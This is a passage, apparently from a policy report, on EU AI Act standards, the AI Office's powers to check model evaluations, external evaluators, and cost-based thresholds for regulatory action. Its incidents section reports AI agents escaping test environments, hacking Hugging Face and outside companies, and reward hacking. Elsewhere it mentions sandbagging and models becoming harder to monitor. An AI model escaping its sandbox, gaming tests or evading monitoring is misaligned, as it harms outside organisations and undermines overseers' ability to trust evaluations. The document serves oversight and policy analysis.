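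If a standard contained a flawed method, the presumption would also protect companies that used it. The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Companies can keep relying on the standard until the Commission acts.

Article 41 gives the Commission a fallback called "common specifications", which it writes itself and adopts as an implementing act. It can use them if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a text that does not meet the request. Common specifications carry the same presumption, and a company that does not follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

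The Commission does not need consensus to adopt common specifications, so it could choose between the auditor's approach and the security specialist's. Officials would then be settling a technical dispute that the specialists had failed to settle, and a company that disagreed could fairly ask what the officials knew that the committee did not. In its reply to the Ombudsman, written before it had cited any AI Act standard, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and it might issue guidance in the meantime. Guidance would come sooner but would not give companies a presumption of conformity.

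In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on standards, including clearer deadlines and clearer conditions for using common specifications. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. A standard that took six years and was published in December 2026 would have been started in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. Even if it took four years, work would have begun within days of that release.

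### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission first formally requested AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025. In a newsletter on the delays, Smith gives two reasons for them. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees, so consensus takes a long time. The Commission had also asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". A committee can usually write down what good companies already do, but in these areas it had to work out good practice while trying to agree on it.

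In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft. They were mainly concerned with the standards' structure and scope, how detailed the technical requirements were, and how the standards fitted together. These were problems of drafting more than of science, so more data would not have fixed them.

The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It concluded that the standard was unsuitable, partly because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk. International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes threats to a company's own goals. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well under the international standard while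 paying little attention to the people its product might hurt. The disagreement resembles a dispute about construct validity, because both sides could agree on every procedure and still be managing different kinds of risk.

By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were worried enough to shorten their own procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

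According to the law firm CMS, supporters thought this balanced urgency with transparency, since the public could still comment at the enquiry stage. Critics thought that a smaller drafting group and compressed steps weakened the principle of consensus, and some of the committee's own drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. A small group's agreement is weaker evidence that the wider field accepts the text, because there will be less sustained opposition with fewer people in the room. The enquiry partly makes up for this, but by then people are commenting on a nearly finished draft.

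EU lawmakers also postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites the late standards as one reason. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to the National Law Review, the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

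The Commission first proposed a more flexible timetable. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the Commission could have brought the duties forward once it decided that adequate standards, common specifications or guidance existed. Systems in the listed areas would then have had six months to comply. The final law uses fixed dates, which companies can plan around more easily, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again or poor.

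### No standard for general-purpose models

None of this work covers the evaluation duty in Article 55. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems. Article 40 also allows for standards on general-purpose models, but MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying them to test the Code of Practice first.

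The 2026 amendments also clarified the Code's legal position. Their preamble states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity. Lawmakers also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act. The AI Office can therefore examine the quality of any evaluation under Article 55, including one from a company that has followed the Code closely.

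There are good reasons to wait before setting a standard. The Code refers to the state of the art, so its requirements can change with the research, whereas a standard stays the same until a committee revises it. The AI Office will also learn from companies' first reports which parts of an evaluation cause the most disagreement. But in the meantime the Office has to settle each disagreement separately, and other companies may not find out what it decided.

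### Procedures, tests and pass marks

A standard on evaluations could fix a procedure, a particular test or a pass mark, and these need very different amounts of evidence.

| What the standard fixes | Example | Evidence it needs | Is there enough now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure | Testers record the model version, prompts, tools, time and number of tasks | That these choices affect results | Yes |
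| A test | Every company uses the same 100 virology tasks | That the tasks measure the ability, and will still do so in several years | Rarely |
| A pass mark | A company adds safeguards if the model passes 70% | How scores relate to real harm, plus a decision about acceptable risk | No |

The case for standardising procedures is strong because small choices can change a score. El Filali and Bedar give several examples. In a multiple-choice test, one laboratory may measure the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter, while another has the model write an answer and grades that. The first method is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it can favour models that suit the format of the questions. Models trained to expect a particular prompt format may do much worse without it, and even the spacing between words can matter. If a second AI model grades the answers, its biases also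 affect the score.

Two laboratories could test the same model on the same questions and report different results without either making a mistake, because they chose to run the test differently. A standard could require both to describe these choices, or to make the same ones, even if experts disagree about what the questions measure.

Laboratories also need to know how large a difference is worth investigating. Suppose two of them follow the same procedure, each with its own random sample of 100 tasks, and the model's true pass rate is 62%. The standard error of the difference between their results is √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 6.9 percentage points, so the results could differ by 13 points through chance. With 1,000 tasks each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. A standard could therefore set a minimum number of tasks, though researchers might struggle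 to write 1,000 good tasks that each take a human expert several hours to complete.

The international network of government AI safety institutes has held joint exercises in which several institutes run the same tests. These exercises are most informative when everyone uses the same tasks and model version and the organisers vary one choice at a time, such as the prompt format, because otherwise nobody can tell which choice caused a difference in results. The method resembles the validation of chemical tests, but it lacks reference cases with known answers, so institutes that all get the same score could still be measuring the wrong thing.

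Writing a particular test into a standard is harder to justify, because benchmarks quickly become too easy. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, considers a benchmark already dead if the best model scores 80% at launch. They think leading models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%. They say MMLU, a broad exam that was once the gold standard for testing professional knowledge, is effectively solved.

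Standards committees would do better to set rules for building, checking and retiring tests than to choose one test hard enough to last. If every current model scores zero on a test, researchers cannot check whether its scores rise with other signs of the same ability, so nobody knows whether the test works. By the time scores vary enough to find out, the standard may be due for revision. If the standard covers only the rules, a smaller body could replace the questions as often as necessary and keep some of them secret, which is impossible when the questions are in a published standard.

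Standards bodies have less evidence for setting a pass mark than for any other part of an evaluation standard, even though a pass mark needs the most. Standards for physical products often include one because engineers can measure when a product fails, such as how much load a ladder bears before it breaks. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at a pass rate of 70% but not at 60%. Even if somebody did, the technical experts on a standards committee would have no special authority to decide how much risk people should accept.

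Standards bodies have so far dealt mostly with procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a product's whole life. The standard can help an auditor find out who approved a test and whether the company kept the results, much as Good Laboratory Practice does for chemicals. But a company could follow it carefully and still run a deception test that measured flattery instead.

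Other bodies address testing more directly. The international organisations ISO and IEC publish documents on how to test AI systems, and NIST has issued guidance on running benchmark evaluations and analysing the results statistically. Companies can use these documents now as evidence of good practice, but following them creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopt them and the Commission cites the adopted versions.

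### Who writes the text

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the JTC 21 committee's minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission did not say how many experts answered, and it admitted that it has no official statistics. An "independent" could be a consultant working for a technology company. The Commission could not check this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body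 appointed each expert.

Other evidence suggests that large companies don't control everything. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. Trade unions, consumer groups and environmental groups also have representatives. The EU gives the four organisations that represent these interests a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards on all subjects. But the Commission acknowledges that they find it hard to take part because the process is long and expensive. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for five years, who will probably influence the details more than a campaigner who attends a few.

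The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Both points are true, and they apply even more strongly to evaluations of advanced models, because few people outside the developers have run such tests at full scale. For the same reason, outsiders would struggle to notice if the developers agreed on a method that suited them.

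The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published two days later, announced that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to press the standards organisations for greater transparency. Under their current code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without consent. Members of the Scientific Panel must declare their interests publicly even though their opinions are not binding, whereas a cited standard changes what a regulator may presume.

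Critics also object that standards are slow and can lock in poor methods. These objections are convincing against standardised tests and pass marks, but weaker against procedures, because a duty to report the number of tasks or the prompt format is unlikely to become harmful as models improve. Some procedural rules could still become outdated. For example, a rule that testers must read a model's written reasoning would lose its value if models stopped writing down what they were doing.

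A standard procedure gives a regulator results it can compare. If one company reports a pass rate of 62% and another 75%, the AI Office cannot tell which model is more capable unless it knows that both companies used the same tasks, similar tools and the same grading method. A shared procedure removes some of the other explanations for the difference. An auditor can also check specific requirements, such as whether the testers saved every output, far more easily than whether the testing was "rigorous".

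In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, but not drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. A scientist who doubts a cited standard on evaluations could therefore read it, but might never learn which objections the committee heard or why it rejected them.

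## What can a regulator do with an evaluation it doubts?

Without a standard for general-purpose models, the AI Office has to judge each company's evaluations itself, and it will sometimes suspect that a reassuring result is wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the Office, has had four powers it can use then.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | What it can learn about an evaluation |
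|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | Whether the tasks, grading or reporting had faults |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so | Whether others get the same result, and whether better elicitation raises the score |
| Article 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model | Little directly, though a company may offer a better test as part of a settlement |
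| Article 101 | Fine the company | Nothing about the model, but companies have more reason to answer accurately |

### Reading the company's records

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. For an evaluation, that could include the tasks, prompts, grading code and full outputs.

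In the earlier example, the model passed 62 of 100 tasks, below the company's limit of 70%. Suppose the records show that 12 of the 38 failures came from tasks with missing files, which no model could have passed. The pass rate on the 88 working tasks is then 62/88, or just over 70%, and the company's own rule requires safeguards. The AI Office would have found a serious fault in internal validity without running the model.

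Records can also reveal choices that look technical but depend on which error a company would rather make. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. If a model passes 55 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 10, this method gives a score of 65%. Counting refusals as failures gives 55%, and leaving them out gives 61%. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, but another company could report a lower score for the same behaviour by leaving refusals out.

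Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which companies make such choices, and the next version of the Code to require companies to explain their choice at each point. Companies could still choose as they liked. The Office would not have to decide which method was best, but it could see if one company consistently chose differently from the rest. The list would have to be short enough for officials to read the explanations.

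Even complete records contain only what the testers tried. If they never gave the model good tools, the records won't show how well it would have done with them.

### Testing the model again

Checking a doubted evaluation requires running the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to do this if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure.

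The Commission can ask for access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can inspect and alter the model's internal state during a test. Its access may match or exceed that of the company's own employees. With the weights, experts could also plant a dangerous ability in a copy of the model to check whether the evaluation detects it, which is called a positive control.

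The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. With logging on, the company could learn the questions and train its next model on them. The company cannot impose technical limits that seriously hinder the testing, which would rule out very tight query limits.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, including members of the Scientific Panel. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI company over at least the previous twelve months. As with the Scientific Panel, a strict reading of these criteria could exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A company can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection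 clearly shows that the expert does not meet the criteria.

Staffing may limit the regulator more than its legal powers do. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit responsible at 36 people, roughly a third of the 100 that the chairs of the Code had recommended. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

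### Requiring measures and imposing fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. Doubt about a company's test is not enough, so the Commission has to produce evidence of its own. The FDA, by contrast, can decline to approve a high-risk device if the manufacturer's evidence is poor. The Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model without meeting the same condition, as long as doing so is "necessary and appropriate", but a withdrawal would be hard to justify with weaker evidence than safeguards require.

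A company can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This may be the most practical way to resolve a scientific dispute. If a company insists its model scores 62% and an official suspects the true score is 72%, they could agree to have outsiders run a new test, with safeguards in place until the results arrive.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the Act.

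The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Companies can challenge a fine in court.

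Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. That is about 15 working days, while the Code of Practice gives 20 as an example of enough time for an evaluation. A company that wanted to answer the Commission's test with a new test might not finish in time unless the Commission allowed more than the minimum.

The regulation also lets the Commission reopen a case it has closed, for example if the company's information was misleading or the model's risks have changed substantially. The FDA lost its case over the Menaflex knee implant partly because it had no such explicit power to correct its own decision. But the regulation's examples don't include a mistake that the Commission's own testers made despite having accurate information.

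### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions in an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, how they monitor use after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.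 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

The questions about external evaluation cover how companies work with evaluators, not whether any particular result was right. That is a sensible place to start with a small staff. If a company answered that testers had four days and a version of the model with its safeguards on, the Office would have a reason to distrust a low score and could then ask for that test's records.

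Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but in October she confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the Office after their models broke out of test environments, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

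The Commission later sent the two companies further questions, to which the Scientific Panel contributed. According to Uuk's summary of another news report, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question bears directly on validity because evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to check for deliberate underperformance.

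### What the incidents say about the tests

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the evaluation's scope.

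The incidents are strong evidence that a model can break into a real company's systems, but weaker evidence that it tends to break rules. A model may cross a boundary because it misunderstands where the test ends, or it may know and continue anyway. Both could leave the same log entries, so experts can agree on every action the model took and still disagree about what to conclude from the incident about loss of control.

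The test results are also in doubt. The testers wrongly thought they were observing a model in a closed environment. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged "reward hacking" in its account of the Hugging Face incident. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, so the score may measure the model's skill at exploiting the test.

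The AI Office could use the incidents to check earlier assessments by asking each company how likely it had thought such an escape was before the incident. The Code already requires companies to consider the past accuracy of similar assessments when they set a safety margin. A company that had rated an escape very unlikely shortly before one happened would have to defend a wider margin for its next model.

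### Whether the Act covers testing at all

Some lawyers think the Commission has no power to pursue these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes that remark and reports an anonymous Commission official's answer that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

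Huxiu gives the textual argument for the lawyers' view. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The duties in Chapter V fall on providers, and a "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market. An experimental model that nobody outside the company can use therefore seems to fall outside all of these duties.

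The Commission can also point to the text of Article 55, which requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. Lawmakers are unlikely to have included that word if development never mattered. But it may refer only to the development of models that a company later releases, so the Commission's case is stronger if the escaped model was an early version of a product than if it was purely an experiment.

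If the Commission loses this argument, it could still demand the records of any test that a company cites in support of a released model. But it would lose influence over how companies test unreleased models, including whether the test environment is secure.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can request documents or test a model without opening proceedings, so a formal investigation would mainly make a fine possible.

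### Scoring external evaluators

The AI Office cannot test every model, so it will depend heavily on the outside evaluators that companies appoint under the Code. It has therefore proposed scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the idea to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October.

According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants gave positive feedback on the proposal but also raised questions and concerns. They asked the Commission's AI Office to clarify parts of the scoring system and suggested criteria for financial and managerial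 independence. The Office says its current view may change as the field develops. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the experts it appoints for its own evaluations, who have separate rules.

Financial independence would need more work. An evaluator paid by a company may be reluctant to risk losing a customer, but one that refuses payment needs donors. A company can still pressure an unpaid evaluator by withholding access to the next model.

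Combining the scores for expertise and independence would create another difficulty, because the choice of weights would decide who may test a model, and no experiment can establish the right weights. Suppose one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for expertise and 4 for independence, and another gets 5 and 9. If both criteria count equally, the second evaluator wins by 7 to 6.5. If expertise counts for 60%, the first wins by 7 to 6.6. A minimum score on each criterion would at least prevent great expertise from making up for a serious conflict of interest.

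A published score would also make it harder for a company to claim that it could not find a qualified evaluator. The AI Office could ask why the company had turned down an applicant with a high score.

But a good evaluator can still run a bad test, especially if it has only four days. Scoring organisations could therefore mislead officials, much as the Klimisch grades did with chemical studies. Reviewing individual evaluations would help. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that a network of evaluators did this at a Commission workshop in 2025, with leading AI companies watching.

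### How much access evaluators have had

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about external testing of their leading models, relying partly on the companies' answers to a survey. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had disclosed nothing relevant. The table shows what the other five disclosed, except that the time for Anthropic's model comes from Charnock and colleagues.

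| Company and model | Time before release | Deepest access reported | Publishing results from before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week for two evaluators | Early version of the model | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | At most 2 to 3 weeks | Version without safety training or filters | After company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 3 to 5 weeks | Safety filters switched off | Google staff wrote the reports |
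| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks for at least one evaluator | Version without safety training or filters | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Version without safety training or filters | Without approval, once the model is out |

Twenty business days is four weeks, and only xAI clearly gave any evaluator that long. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time. Each figure except Anthropic's is the longest time that any of the company's evaluators received, so others may have had much less.

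None of the companies reported letting evaluators see a model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues call it "black-box" access when testers can only send questions and read the answers. They propose two deeper levels: "grey-box" access, which adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and "white-box" access, which lets testers examine everything and retrain the model.

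They match the three levels of access to terms in the Code: black-box is best practice, grey-box is the state of the art, and white-box is more innovative still. By this classification, even the companies in the table that gave evaluators the most access fell short of the state of the art. The AI Office has not adopted the classification, but it could use it to compare companies' answers to the August requests.

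Access can also vary between evaluators of the same model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic gave METR 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before release but gave the UK's AI Security Institute no access. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. She argues that either decision may have been reasonable, but that nobody outside Anthropic had a say in it.

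### Evaluators inside the company

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on "embedded evaluation". The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this, though METR did not have unrestricted access.

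An embedded evaluator could learn things that an ordinary test would miss. She might find that engineers routinely get better results from a model than the safety team did, or that the company tried five versions of a test and reported one. She could also see models that the company uses internally but doesn't plan to release, which matters if those are the models that escape.

The Office has asked which internal records evaluators should see, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It has also asked on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state what is missing and how this affects the conclusions. Because of redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic, outsiders had to take some of the estimates on trust.

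Working alongside a company's staff for months may also make an evaluator less willing to criticise them. The Office suggests rotating individual evaluators and requiring a gap before they can take certain other jobs. A drawback of rotation is that a newcomer needs weeks to learn how a company works.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies instead, according to Martino Lena. Public officials would not depend on a company for income or future access. But sending two people to each of five companies would occupy more than a quarter of a 36-person unit.

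### California and New York

Two American states have chosen a narrower approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, tests its models against them and uses outside evaluators. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

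The law sets no standard for how good the tests must be, whereas the EU requires state-of-the-art evaluation. A company does have to explain how it takes account of recognised standards and best practice. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, by banning companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required companies to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure and on requiring companies to follow their own frameworks.

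Suppose a company promises to test for biological risk with a set of 50 questions, does so, and reports the score accurately. If experts think the questions are far too easy, the AI Office can argue that the evaluation did not reflect the state of the art and so breached Article 55. California's attorney general would probably have no case, because the company kept its promise. If the company had skipped the test, California would have a simpler case than the AI Office, because it would need only the framework and the company's records, while the AI Office might have to prove what the state of the art was at the time.

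This approach gives companies a reason to promise little. A guarantee that evaluators will have "adequate time" is much harder to breach than a guarantee of 20 business days. SB 53 partly counters this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could violate that rule by citing its 50 easy questions as proof that a model posed no biological risk. The validity of the test would then matter, because a court would have to decide whether anyone could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from the score.

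SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that a company uses only internally. A company's framework must cover the risk that such a model gets around human oversight, and the company must regularly send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state. Huxiu points out that the main disclosure duties in state laws begin only when a company deploys a model. Even so, if a model escaped from a company's own systems in California, officials would not have to argue that the law applied before asking whether the company had followed its framework.

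## How can a regulator decide before the experts agree?

The AI Office can order safeguards once it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a model. The AI Act doesn't specify how probable a harm must be to meet that standard, so two officials who accept the same evaluation could still disagree about whether to act. Philosophers and doctors have worked on this problem for decades, and they usually start by considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

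### Why the evidence required depends on the cost of error

No experiment proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this judgement depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

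Jeffrey (1956) objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should leave this choice to others. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who declares it safe cannot serve both the vet and the doctor. If the scientist instead reports the probability that it is safe, the vet and the doctor can each decide whether to use it. An AI evaluator could likewise report a probability to two officials, one considering a public release and the other a trial in a few vetted laboratories.

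Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view.

Climate scientists come fairly close to what Jeffrey wanted. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the UN's climate panel expresses uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and attaches comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Bommasani knew of no established process for forming scientific consensus on AI policy.

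A more practical difficulty is that scientists make choices about error long before they report a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives an example from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, and pathologists later examined the same liver slides twice more, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the request of the paper industry. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. In the last, seven pathologists could not agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin limits after that count.

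Pathologists tend to exaggerate the danger if they count every borderline growth as cancer, and to understate it if they count none. Hiding the dose labels would not have solved this, because visible liver damage revealed which rats had received the higher doses. An official who sees only the final count cannot tell which way the pathologists leaned. AI evaluators make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a model's refusal counts as a success or a failure.

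Jeffrey's division of labour can therefore work only if scientists also disclose how they handled doubtful cases, such as refusals. They could report one score that counts every refusal as a failure and another that counts every refusal as a success. If even the second score is below the limit, the official can ignore the dispute about refusals.

### A rule for acting on a probability

Once an official has a probability, a simple rule connects it to the costs of error. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C1 the cost of requiring safeguards for a harmless model, and C2 the cost of failing to require them for a dangerous one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C2. Acting is cheaper if

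p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

C2 should include only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. Doctors use the same threshold rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Substituting C2 for B and C1 for H gives the formula above.

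Suppose missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as burdening a harmless one. The official should then act if the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A sceptical expert puts that probability at 2% and a worried expert puts it at 30%. The average of their estimates is 16%, so the official should act. The conclusion would change only if the official gave the worried expert's estimate less than about 10% of the weight.

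The experts' disagreement affects the decision only if a missed danger is between about 2.3 and 49 times as bad as a needless safeguard. Above that range, even the sceptic's 2% is enough to justify acting, and below it, even the worried expert's 30% is too low. Within the range, the official may learn more from examining how bad each mistake would be than from another round of argument about the model. At a ratio of five, for instance, the threshold for acting rises to about 17%, and the average estimate of 16% is no longer high enough to justify it.

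People who have never written down the harms they are weighing may use a threshold very different from the one those harms imply. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when to treat patients who might have tuberculosis. Thresholds calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment were around 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of tuberculosis was below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. In a small study from Rwanda, including the cost of treatment and this regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%.

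A regulator may have a similar bias, because a company that faces needless safeguards will complain at once, while a danger the regulator missed may go unnoticed. But the doctors' higher thresholds are not necessarily a mistake. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that a warning system can do better with a threshold above the simple cost ratio if its users are intolerant of false alarms. If an AI regulator repeatedly restricted harmless models, companies and politicians might likewise take its next warning less seriously.

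### What the rule leaves out

An official using the rule can count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule fails when the probability and the costs are not independent, as when doctors define a disease by the event the treatment is meant to prevent. If "dangerous" means that a model could help a novice make a virus, the official should reduce C2 to allow for the chance that nobody tries. But if the worried expert's 30% estimate already allows for that chance, reducing C2 as well would understate the danger.

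The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. The company and its customers bear most of C1 and the public bears most of C2, so an official who compares the two has already decided how much each group's losses matter.

The rule also assumes that the official must decide now. Often it would be better to run another test first. de Rooij and colleagues set out the formulas doctors use for this. If a test flags a share Se of dangerous models and clears a share Sp of harmless ones, it is worth running when p lies between

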